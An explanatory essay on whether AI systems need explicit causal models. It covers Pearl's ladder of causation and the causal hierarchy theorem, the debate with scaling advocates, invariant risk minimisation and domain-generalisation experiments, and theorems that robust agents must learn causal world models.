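# Is explicit causal reasoning necessary for robust and safe AI?

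## What a causal model adds, and the dispute over learning from data alone

Most machine learning works by finding statistical patterns. A program receives many examples, such as X-ray images labeled with diagnoses, and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit. It does not distinguish between useful patterns by why they hold. For example, a disease may leave a certain shadow on the lung, and the hospital with the sickest patients may happen to own a particular scanner. Both the shadow and the scanner help the program predict the diagnosis, but only the shadow will still help in a different hospital.

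Causal inference, a field that draws on statistics, computer science, economics and epidemiology, deals with this difference. It offers methods for working out what an action would do, rather than which things usually occur together. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems need such methods built in. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the 2011 Turing Award for work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, holds that a machine trained on patterns alone cannot reason about actions and will fail when its surroundings change. Others expect large systems trained on enough data to learn the causal knowledge they need. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as "data" and what counts as "having a causal model".

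### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal model describes which variables influence which, and how, in enough detail to compute the effects of acting on them. Its causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, and its structural equations specify how each effect depends on its causes. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard definition, in which every variable of interest has one equation that fixes its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. The background factors follow some probability distribution. Like assignments in a computer program, the equations run in one direction, from cause to effect, and cannot be rearranged as in algebra.

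Suppose someone has watched a machine with an indicator lamp, X, and a pump, Y, for a year. Both were on for 45 per cent of the year, both were off for 45 per cent, only the lamp was on for 5 per cent, and only the pump was on for 5 per cent. Each was therefore on half the time, and the probability that the pump was running when the lamp was on was P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

Two wirings could produce this record. In one, a sensor on the pump reads the lamp and starts the pump when the lamp comes on, with an error one time in ten. In the other, the running pump lights the lamp, with the same error rate. Suppose someone now forces the lamp on. This is an intervention, written do(X=1), which means setting a variable to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. In the equations, an intervention replaces the line that normally determines X with X := 1 and leaves every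 other line alone. The pump now runs with probability 0.9 if the lamp starts the pump, but still runs half the time if the pump lights the lamp. A third wiring, in which a hidden timer switches both, also fits the record.

| | Lamp starts pump | Pump lights lamp | Hidden timer switches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the pump is on when someone sees the lamp on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance the pump is on when someone forces the lamp on | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
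| Chance the lamp is on when someone forces the pump on | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Another year of watching would not help, since all three columns share the top row.

A counterfactual goes beyond an intervention by stating what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Suppose that the lamp does start the pump, and that at noon yesterday both were on. Would the pump have been running if the lamp had been off? The calculation uses what happened at noon to narrow down the background factors, then replaces the lamp's equation, then works out the pump again. If the sensor's only fault is to misread the lamp one time in ten, it must have been reading correctly at noon, so the pump would not have run. Now suppose instead that the pump follows the lamp 80 per cent of the time, sticks on 10 per cent of the time and sticks off the other 10. Under either fault, the pump runs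 with probability 0.9 when the lamp is forced on and 0.1 when it is forced off. But in the sticking case there is one chance in nine that the pump was stuck on at noon and would have run anyway. Even unlimited experiments on the lamp therefore cannot determine whether the pump would have run.

Pearl arranges these kinds of question on a "ladder of causation" with three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining).

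### What observation leaves open

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that cases like the lamp and the pump are the norm. In their terms, a level of the ladder "collapses" into a lower one if every causal model that matches the true one on the lower level also matches it on the higher. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that if you draw a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of getting one in which levels collapse is zero. The only exceptions are models in which imagining collapses into doing, for instance because one variable copies another without any noise. Doing never collapses into seeing, because for any causal model, some other model yields exactly the same observations but different effects of interventions. The proof mainly uses a general version of the hidden timer, a single background factor that drives every variable and reproduces all the correlations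 while no variable affects any other.

A medical example in the same chapter shows how badly observation can mislead. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. All of the resistant patients survive with a certain drug, and 70 per cent survive without it. None of the other patients survive with the drug, and 30 per cent survive without it. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this population only resistant patients show. The hospital records would therefore show 74 per cent survival among the treated and 32 per cent among the untreated, and anyone reading them would want the drug for everybody. But only 25 per cent of patients would survive if everybody took the drug, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The drug looks good in the records because doctors give it mostly to resistant patients, who are more likely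 to survive with or without it.

The theorem covers only what can be established from purely observational data without further assumptions, which is narrower than people sometimes take it to be. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of their field consists of showing which modest assumptions make a causal question answerable. The theorem also does not determine what form causal information must take inside a machine that has it.

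An explicit causal model is a causal graph or set of equations that exists as a separate part of a system, which the system reasons over and people can inspect. Implicit causal knowledge is causal information contained in a trained system's behaviour or weights, with no separate component that represents it. A control program that stores the line "pump := lamp, with 10 per cent error" has an explicit model, and an engineer who rewires the machine can open the program and edit that line. A neural network that correctly predicts what forcing the lamp will do has implicit knowledge if nobody can locate where it stores the causal link. By the theorem, causal answers need some input beyond passive observation, but that alone is no reason to prefer one kind over the other.

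### Pearl's case in 2018, and Marcus's

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argued that machine learning operates almost entirely at the level of association. No learning machine then in operation, he wrote, could therefore answer a question about an action it had not met before, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. Researchers had objected that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is far more sophisticated than fitting a curve to points. Pearl answered that a system that only optimises some property of the observed data stays at the level of association, whatever the property and however sophisticated the method. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he called the achievements of deep learning "curve fitting", though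 of a complex and nontrivial sort.

The constructive half of the paper lists seven tasks that causal models make possible. One is the control of confounding, which is the trouble in the drug example: something influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers. Given a graph in which a variable Z accounts for the link, the effect of X on Y follows from ordinary records by the formula

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z=z) P(Z=z),

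that is, take the survival rate of treated patients separately for each value of Z, then average using each group's share of the whole population. With high blood pressure as Z, the hospital records give 1 × 0.2375 for patients with the symptom and about 0.016 × 0.7625 for those without, which comes to 0.25. This is the true figure for treating everyone, and it took no experiment to get there.

Getting this answer required a graph. Pearl notes that the data can neither confirm nor refute the arrows in a graph of this form, so the answer depends entirely on the assumptions behind them. An explicit model makes those assumptions visible and open to debate, but it does not supply them, and a wrong graph would have produced a wrong number just as easily.

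Another task on the list is computing counterfactuals about individuals, which courts need when they ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action. The task that bears most directly on AI is robustness. Pearl argues that a machine trained in one environment cannot do well in another unless someone identifies which mechanisms have changed, and that associations are not enough to identify them because different mechanisms can produce the same surface change. He concludes that robustness "requires a causal model of the environment". Here Pearl moves from a theorem to something closer to a forecast. A robust machine could need causal information from somewhere without needing engineers to equip it with graphs and a calculus for them. The paper's evidence that engineers must supply these tools is mainly that the tools exist and work.

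Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, reached a similar position from the study of the human mind. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) lists ten weaknesses of the method, including its need for large amounts of data, its poor transfer to new situations and its failure to separate causation from correlation. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which handle explicit variables and rules as algebra or an ordinary computer program does. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he named four ingredients: a hybrid architecture, a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, machinery for reasoning over it, and "cognitive models", which are internal records of what exists in a situation and how it changes.

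Marcus still holds this thesis and has since offered new evidence for it. In essays from 2025 he points to language models that can state the rules of chess but still make illegal moves, which he takes as a sign that they keep no reliable record of the board. He also argues that AI companies have been moving towards hybrids without admitting it, because they let their models write and run code, and a code interpreter is a symbolic system. He has a point, but a code interpreter is a general-purpose tool with no causal graph in it, and writing a small simulation when one is needed is quite different from keeping the standing store of causal knowledge that Marcus asked for in 2020.

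### The reply from scale

The best-known argument against building such structure in comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that encode human understanding of a domain. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human chess knowledge. The same happened in Go twenty years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and it then hinders progress. Sutton wants builders to include only methods for discovering structure, and to leave out their own simple ideas about space,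 objects or symmetries.

"The Bitter Lesson" never mentions causal models. Sutton's history counts against programmers filling in the contents of a causal model by hand, as they do when they draw a causal graph, but much less against a system having a causal model. A chess program that searches millions of positions relies on an exact, hand-written account of what every legal move does to the board, which is an explicit model of the effects of actions. The approach that lost out in 1997 was programming in human advice about strategy.

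Sutton also doesn't think that language models are what the lesson recommends. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but don't have one themselves, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they used enormous amounts of computation but then ran into the limits of human text. He wants systems to learn from experience instead, by acting and observing the consequences. This is consistent with Pearl's ladder, because a learner that acts is gathering data on the second level.

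A more direct reply to Pearl concerns the data. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a learner can get causal information from records of what other agents did and what happened as a result, from the results of its own actions, or from texts that describe causes. The internet is full of such material, including trial reports, recipes and accounts of someone fixing a bug. This doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, which is only about observations.

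Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asking whether a system could learn to experiment purely from records of someone else's experiments. In their simplest set-up, each episode used a new random causal graph connecting five variables, A to E. An expert program intervened on every variable in turn to see what it affected, then received a target variable and chose the intervention that would raise it most. A neural network learned to imitate recordings of the expert and took no actions during training. The researchers kept graphs in which D influenced E, even indirectly, out of the training data.

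They then let the network act in graphs where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the optimal policy more closely than they matched four cruder strategies, such as going by correlations or repeating the earlier action that had given the target its highest value. This was difficult because the network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, and nothing built in made it treat D and E like A and B. In a version with ten variables and a cue marking the five relevant ones, it also learned to experiment only on those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

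Language helped a good deal in harder tasks. In one, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and agents had to find out by experiment which feature determined the reward. They learned this much more readily when they were also trained to predict short explanations of what each experiment had revealed. The researchers then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward, and the test was a case in which the third did. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

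The imitating network learned a method for finding causes and stored it in its weights, without a component for storing a graph. That is a fairly strong kind of implicit causal knowledge. The result is still consistent with the causal ladder, because the network relied on interventions. Its training records were full of them, and a follow-up test confirmed that it had to intervene for itself at the end, since watching the new graph was not enough. The expert it imitated also already knew how to solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge earlier work by Ortega and colleagues, who showed that imitation can go wrong when the expert acts on information that the learner cannot see. They also expect active training to give more robust results than passive training, and their graphs were small, had no feedback loops and allowed only a few kinds of experiment. The result refutes the claim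 that passive training can never produce a usable causal strategy, but finding out how much causal knowledge today's large models have requires tests on those models.

### What Pearl conceded, and what he did not

ChatGPT made Pearl revise part of his argument. In September 2023 his co-author Mackenzie asked him whether AI was still stuck on the bottom level of the ladder (*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie 2023). Pearl replied that he had needed "to reconsider my proof" that observational studies cannot answer causal queries, because he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information. The restrictions of the ladder, he said, "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle in which a captain signals, two riflemen fire and a prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would be alive if the first rifleman had held his fire.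 After some coaxing, ChatGPT answered correctly that the second rifleman's shot would have been enough, and correctly called this overdetermination.

He had two reservations. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT "doesn't have a causal model itself", and that anyone who gave it a problem with the same structure about inoculations would have to coax it from scratch. He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" because a system that has played many games can compare moves it has tried, but cannot work out the effect of an untried move or of two actions together. The remark about inoculations is a claim about how one program generalised in 2023, based on a few informal trials, and results from newer systems could contradict it without affecting the theory.

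In the spring of 2024, the podcaster Aleksander Molak put Lampinen and colleagues' argument to Pearl in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*. Pearl accepted that language models are not bound by the ladder, because their data come from people who have causal models. But he said that copying somebody's model is not the same as learning it from data. He described what the programs do with all the models they copy as "a salad of associations", and added that he did not know how the salad works. This was softer than his flat denial the year before, since he could hardly rule out that the programs contain a causal model if he did not know how they work inside. He still held that even an infinite amount of observational data would not lift a learner from the first level to the second.

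Pearl gave the most careful version in a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*. He said that language models do not violate the ladder, because they take in world models that human authors have already loaded with assumptions. This is better put than the 2023 remark that the restrictions no longer hold, since the theorem still stands and only Pearl's view of which level the training data belong to has changed. He remains doubtful about where the technology leads. The podcaster Sam Harris (2026), in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, lists why language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence among the topics of their January conversation. Pearl told The Peterman Post that he prefers to use language models for statistical estimation and join them to an explicit calculus of interventions and counterfactuals.

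He also proposed testing whether a system could do a scientist's work if it had raw records of patients, smoking and cancer, no access to articles that interpret them, and the chance to run some experiments. Pearl thought that the language models of the time would fail. He acknowledged that a human scientist would also fail with the records alone, so passing depends on whether the system picks informative experiments and reads the results correctly. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained did both with five variables, after watching an expert do so.

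## Whether built-in causal structure makes predictions more robust

Pearl claims that robustness requires a causal model. One way to test this is under distribution shift, when people use a system in conditions that differ from those in which it learned. If he is right, systems with built-in causal structure should lose less accuracy under such a shift than systems that exploit every pattern in their data. Researchers have spent years trying to show this on real data, mostly without success.

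### Independent mechanisms

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, explain why causal structure ought to help. One of their examples is the altitude A and average temperature T of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The joint distribution of the two can be written in two ways:

P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T).

The first version follows the causal direction, since altitude affects temperature. The two countries have stations at different altitudes, so P(A) differs between them, but the physics behind P(T | A) stays nearly the same. In the second version, both factors change, because the likely altitude of a station with a given temperature depends on how many stations are at each altitude.

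With more variables, the causal version has one factor for each variable: its probability given its direct causes. Schölkopf and colleagues call these factors mechanisms and assume they are independent, so changing one doesn't change the others and knowing one reveals nothing about the others. Their "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis is that a small change in conditions usually alters only a few mechanisms. A model with a separate module for each mechanism would then need updates to only a few modules, and could learn them from few examples. This is a hypothesis about how the world tends to change, and they argue for it in a review paper without testing it.

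Weather records list variables such as altitude and temperature, but images contain only pixels, which do not cause one another. A model that learns from images must first identify the causal variables, a task known as causal representation learning. Schölkopf and colleagues write the image as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where both the causal variables S and the function G are unknown. Infinitely many combinations of S and G would produce the same images, so data from a single set of conditions cannot identify the right one.

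Watching things change helps a learner recover causal variables. If a finger moves and a cube falls, many pixels change, but a good representation changes in only two places. However, the variables a learner can recover depend on the changes it sees. There is also no single correct level of detail, since an object can be one variable for one task and a dozen for another.

### Invariant risk minimisation

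*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that does not require drawing a graph over pixels. Plain training pools all the data and minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the data separated by environment, such as hospital or country, and looks for relationships that hold in every environment. It aims to avoid spurious correlations, like the one between scanner and diagnosis in the X-ray example, which hold in the training data but fail when conditions change because no stable mechanism produces them.

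In their main demonstration, a network classifies handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a prediction based on shape alone can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. They then colour each image red if its label is "high" and green if it is "low", with deliberate errors in 20 per cent of images in the first training environment, 10 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the test environment. If the two training environments are the same size, a network that relies only on colour will be right 85 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent in the test.

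IRM divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts something from the image, and a classifier w, which turns the extract into an answer. A single w must be the best possible classifier in every training environment at once. Suppose that Φ extracts the colour. A red image is "high" with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, so no single classifier gives the best probabilities in both, and IRM rules this Φ out. If Φ extracts the shape, the corresponding probability is 0.75 in both environments and one classifier will do. A Φ that extracts nothing would also satisfy the condition, so IRM takes the representation with the lowest error among those that satisfy it:

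minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ arg min over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e,

where Rᵉ is the average error in environment e.

This is hard to solve, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1 and replaces the constraints with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

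The penalty measures how quickly the error in each environment would change if someone scaled the network's scores slightly up or down. A network that relies on colour, with a compromise confidence of 85 per cent, is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Rescaling its scores would reduce the error in both, so both add to the penalty. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

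Plain training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in the training environments and 17.1 per cent in the test, much worse than guessing. IRM reached 70.8 and 66.9 per cent. A network given the digits only in greyscale, which therefore could not use colour, reached 73.5 and 73.0 per cent.

The same paper links invariance to causation by showing that a predictor is invariant across all interventions that leave the target's own mechanism essentially unchanged exactly when it uses only the target's direct causes. A network trained with IRM still contains no causal graph, so any causal knowledge it gains is implicit, even though the designers of the training method drew on causal theory.

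The theoretical guarantees for invariant risk minimization are narrow. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance carries over from the training environments to new ones, but only for a linear setting, and they could not prove a nonlinear version. Even in the linear setting, the number of environments required grows with the size of the representation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the penalty used in practice fails on some variants of the coloured-digits task, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and shape is not.

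### Tests on images and tables

Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, soon ran a broader test in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared nine training methods, including plain training and IRM, on seven collections of images. Each collection had several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and they held out one domain at a time for testing. They trained 45,900 networks, and no method beat plain training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. When they tuned the settings on the training domains, plain training averaged 67.0 per cent and IRM 66.0. Their version of plain training also beat the best published results on four of the collections. They suspect that much of its strength comes from a larger network, careful tuning and altered copies of the training images.

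Even on the coloured digits, IRM did no better than plain training, averaging 51.8 per cent accuracy against 52.0. It did clearly better, by 70.2 to 58.5, only when the researchers chose settings such as λ by checking results in the test domain. People deploying a system somewhere new usually cannot do that, and tuning on the training domains tends to favour colour, because colour predicts the label there. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found a similar pattern in medical data with artificial shifts. Methods designed for new domains beat plain training significantly only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained without the correlation.

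These experiments leave open whether the causal methods failed to find the causes, or found them and gained nothing. Nastl and Hardt addressed this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) by choosing the causes by hand. For 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature "causal" if it almost certainly influences the target and the reverse is hard to argue. A longer list of "arguably causal" features added those that plausibly influence the target, even if the target may also influence them. They called a feature "anti-causal" if the target almost certainly influences it and the reverse is hard to argue.

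One task was to predict whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis, with domains defined by race. Only four of the 25 features were on the strict list: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The longer list had 17, including diet, exercise and obesity. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it was not on the strict list because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Six features were anti-causal, including high blood pressure, strokes and having health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy.

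In all 16 tasks, the predictors using every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the original domain and the new one. Predictors using the longer causal list were more accurate than those using the strict one. Using only the strict list did not make accuracy more stable either, since in seven tasks those predictors lost significantly more accuracy between domains than the predictors using every feature. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. IRM and four related methods could be run on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and they never beat standard models trained on the longer causal list.

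A single misclassified feature does not explain this. Nastl and Hardt removed and added features one at a time, and also tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only exceptions came from predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new domain, although the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

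The strict lists made for a rather weak comparison, because in seven of the tasks the models trained on them did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. The longer lists make a fairer comparison, but the models trained on them didn't perform best either. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, which guarantees only that causal predictors have the best worst-case performance. That guarantee assumes that the table contains all of the target's direct causes, that the target's own mechanism stays the same, and that the other variables may shift by any amount. Real tables lack some causes, and many real shifts are mild. Mechanisms can also differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

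### The replies

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the datasets where models using only causal features had fallen furthest behind models using every feature. The datasets covered income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the features labelled causal, such as birthplace and race in the income data, were the ones whose link with the target changed most between domains, while many of those labelled non-causal kept almost the same link. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured factors were influencing both the features and the target. A model with every feature does well on these datasets because it can use the stable features labelled non-causal.

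That explains the result well, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to use causal features in practice. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research literature to choose causal features, as a careful practitioner would. If people learn that a feature was not a stable cause only when its link to the outcome changes in the new domain, they learn it too late to follow the advice to use causal features.

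Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when causal predictors do better. They generated the target as y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features and s is 1 in training. The model with every feature predicted better when s stayed at 1 in the test data, but the model with x alone predicted better when s became −1, which reverses the links with r. Because r helps to generate y, the simulation strictly compares a stable link with an unstable one. The results match the theory, but they cannot show how often such reversals happen.

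Benchmarks may contain too few spurious correlations to test whether causal structure makes predictions more robust. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives theoretical grounds for trusting a benchmark as a test of causal representations when its non-causal correlations reverse, or become weak enough, in the test data. On such benchmarks, a model's accuracy in familiar conditions is a poor guide to its accuracy in new ones. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, notes that, apart from the coloured digits, the collections used by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz contain no explicit spurious correlations.

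The benchmarks may therefore mostly have tested causal methods in conditions where they could do little to improve predictions. Whether conditions outside the benchmarks differ has to be tested, and Nastl and Hardt reasonably put the burden of finding examples on those who recommend the methods. They name two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

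### When partial causal knowledge pays

A causal model can support a better rule than "use only the causes". If it also shows which mechanisms have shifted, we can tell which effects are still safe to use for prediction. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified model of skin cancer that has two causes and two symptoms. The target Y is the sum of the causes plus noise, and each symptom is Y plus its own noise. Each noise term has variance 1.

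The causes together therefore give one noisy reading of Y, with an average squared error of 1. Averaging in one symptom lowers the error to 1/2, and averaging in both lowers it to 1/3. If one symptom reads t units higher in a new group of patients, the average of the three readings shifts up by t/3, and its error rises to 1/3 + t²/9.

| Features used | Error at t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
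| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using only the causes as features is never the best choice here, and it beats using all the features only when t exceeds about 2.4. Nastl and Hardt's experiment is therefore evidence against restricting a model to causes, but much weaker evidence against using a causal model to decide which features to keep.

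Choosing the middle row requires knowing which symptom has shifted, and data from the old patients can't reveal that, however much there is. Kostin and colleagues study how far a few labelled examples from the new group can make up for this missing knowledge. Partial causal knowledge gives a list of candidate feature sets, and the learner has to find a good one. The difficulty depends on Δ, the gap in error between the best candidate and its rivals in the new domain. If data from the old domain are plentiful and the best candidate is accurate enough, the number of new examples needed to match it is on the order of 1/Δ times the logarithm of the number of remaining candidates, above a minimum that depends on the number of features. They also prove that no algorithm can reliably match the best candidate with fewer than a constant times 1/Δ new examples, even with only two candidates and unlimited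 old data.

Large shifts create large margins because the error of the unstable candidates grows with t². Causal knowledge therefore helps most when conditions change a lot. When the margins are small, knowing that the best candidate is on the list does not help, because the learner cannot tell which one it is. However, a wrong choice then adds little error.

Kostin and colleagues, including Bareinboim, acknowledge that plain training often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They say this is because the available data usually aren't enough to identify the invariant features, and because those features may predict poorly even when they are known. Their theorems cover only linear regression. They also tried the approach on gene-expression data, using nine genes as features and a tenth as the target. A standard statistical test for invariant feature sets accepted none, so they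 had to treat all 512 possible subsets as candidates, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

### More varied data instead

The argument from scale is that models can instead become robust by training on so much varied data that the spurious correlations cancel out. This depends on the variety of the data as well as the amount. In the coloured-digits task, colour predicts the label correctly more often than shape does in both training environments, so a model trained in the ordinary way would rely on colour even with infinitely many images from them. Adding an environment where the correlation doesn't hold would help.

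*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports the effect of adding such an environment. When colour in the extra environment pointed the same way as in the majority, accuracy in the worst environment remained far below typical accuracy. When it pointed the opposite way, the gap was much smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated the general point in a dialogue at the end of their paper. A fictional student observes that plain training can achieve invariance if some predictor makes no errors in any environment, but that it would need data from a great many environments.

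Engineers can also add variety by training on altered copies of images, such as cropped, flipped or recoloured ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of this as removing features, since a network that sees every object in many colours learns to ignore colour. It works if the alterations happen to remove the spurious correlation. To choose them, the engineer needs some idea of what is irrelevant to the answer, and so supplies a little causal knowledge. The researchers left such alterations out of the coloured-digit test because too much prior knowledge would have spoiled it.

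*When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, traces the success of all-feature models to hidden factors that influence both the features and the target and whose distribution differs between places. Extra features can make predictions more stable by carrying information about a hidden factor, even if they are neither causes nor effects of the target. In the paper's tests of Nastl and Hardt's three kinds of feature list, boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables, were 69.9 per cent accurate in new domains with the strict causal list, 76.7 per cent with the longer one and 77.0 per cent with every feature. IRM scored 61.2, 63.0 and 64.9 per cent.

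A little data from the new domain can also substitute for causal knowledge. In the skin-cancer example, Kostin and colleagues ran their procedure with three lists of candidates, one based on full causal knowledge, one based on a comparison of two old domains, and one containing every possible subset of features. When the shift was large, four labelled examples from the new group were enough for all three lists to reach the error of the best stable predictor. At medium shifts, four examples were too few to rule out the bad candidates, and the longer lists did worse, but the gap narrowed with eight. Full causal knowledge saved only a few examples in this small problem. It would be more useful where nobody can collect examples of the new conditions beforehand.

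## Whether ordinary training can produce causal knowledge

A system with no built-in causal structure may still pick up causal knowledge in training, as Lampinen and colleagues' imitation-trained network did with five variables. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind proved that if an agent keeps performing well when conditions change, it must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its design and training.

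### What an agent's choices reveal

The theorem concerns an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and on the state of its environment. The environment changes through "local interventions", or random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on other variables, such as setting it to a value, adding a constant or switching its on and off values. The agent knows which change has happened but gets no training under it. Its regret is how much worse it does than the best possible policy in the same situation.

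In the earlier lamp and pump example, suppose an agent can choose either a sure payment of 0.7 or a bet that pays 1 if the pump is running. Before the agent chooses, someone forces the lamp on with probability q, and otherwise forces the pump off. The agent knows q but cannot see which of the two happened. If the lamp starts the pump nine times in ten, the bet is worth 0.9q on average, so a perfect agent switches to the bet when q passes 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. An observer who knows the payoffs and sees the value of q at which the agent switches can calculate the 0.9. If the lamp has no effect on the pump, the bet is never worth more than 0.5 and the agent never takes it.

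That refusal shows only that the pump runs less than 70 per cent of the time when someone forces the lamp on. To find the exact figure, the observer changes the other part of the mixture so that someone forces the pump on instead of off. The bet is then worth 1 − 0.5q, and the agent gives it up at q = 0.6, from which the observer can work out that the pump runs 50 per cent of the time when someone forces the lamp on. Repeating the procedure with the lamp forced off completes the description of the link.

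The general proof works backwards from the payoff. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent that controls its payoff despite disturbances must know how the direct causes of the payoff work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on. For almost all environments, perfect choices under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the payoff. The theorem does not cover variables that don't influence the payoff. For example, if the pump lights the lamp and the lamp affects nothing else, an agent whose payoff depends only on the pump can ignore the lamp.

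A second theorem covers agents that make mistakes, as real agents do. In the first version of the bet, an agent whose regret never exceeds 0.02 might switch anywhere between q = 0.76 and q = 0.80, and the observer's estimate would be between about 0.88 and 0.93. In general, when the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, though the recovered graph may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

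The causal hierarchy theorem still applies. If the training data don't show which of two variables causes the other, no amount of training on them can guarantee an agent that copes with every shift, as Richens and Everitt themselves point out. They proved that robust agents have causal knowledge, but they did not prove that ordinary training produces robust agents.

### Limits and extensions

The theorem requires the agent to cope with shifts in every variable that influences its payoff, including variables it never observes. The differences between the domains in Nastl and Hardt's tables were much less extensive, so good accuracy there implies little about causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts have learned some of the causal model, but they did not prove how much.

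The result also requires that the agent's decision not affect the relevant parts of the environment, so it covers predicting which patients are at risk but not treating them. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, says this confines the result to "a very limited set of decision tasks". Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed the restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their work covers cases like a sprinkler controller rewarded for wet grass and penalized for using water, where the decision affects the grass and the grass affects the payoff. But at least in the workshop version, their *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, the observer must already know how the decision affects the variables directly downstream of it, and uses the agent's choices to recover the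 rest.

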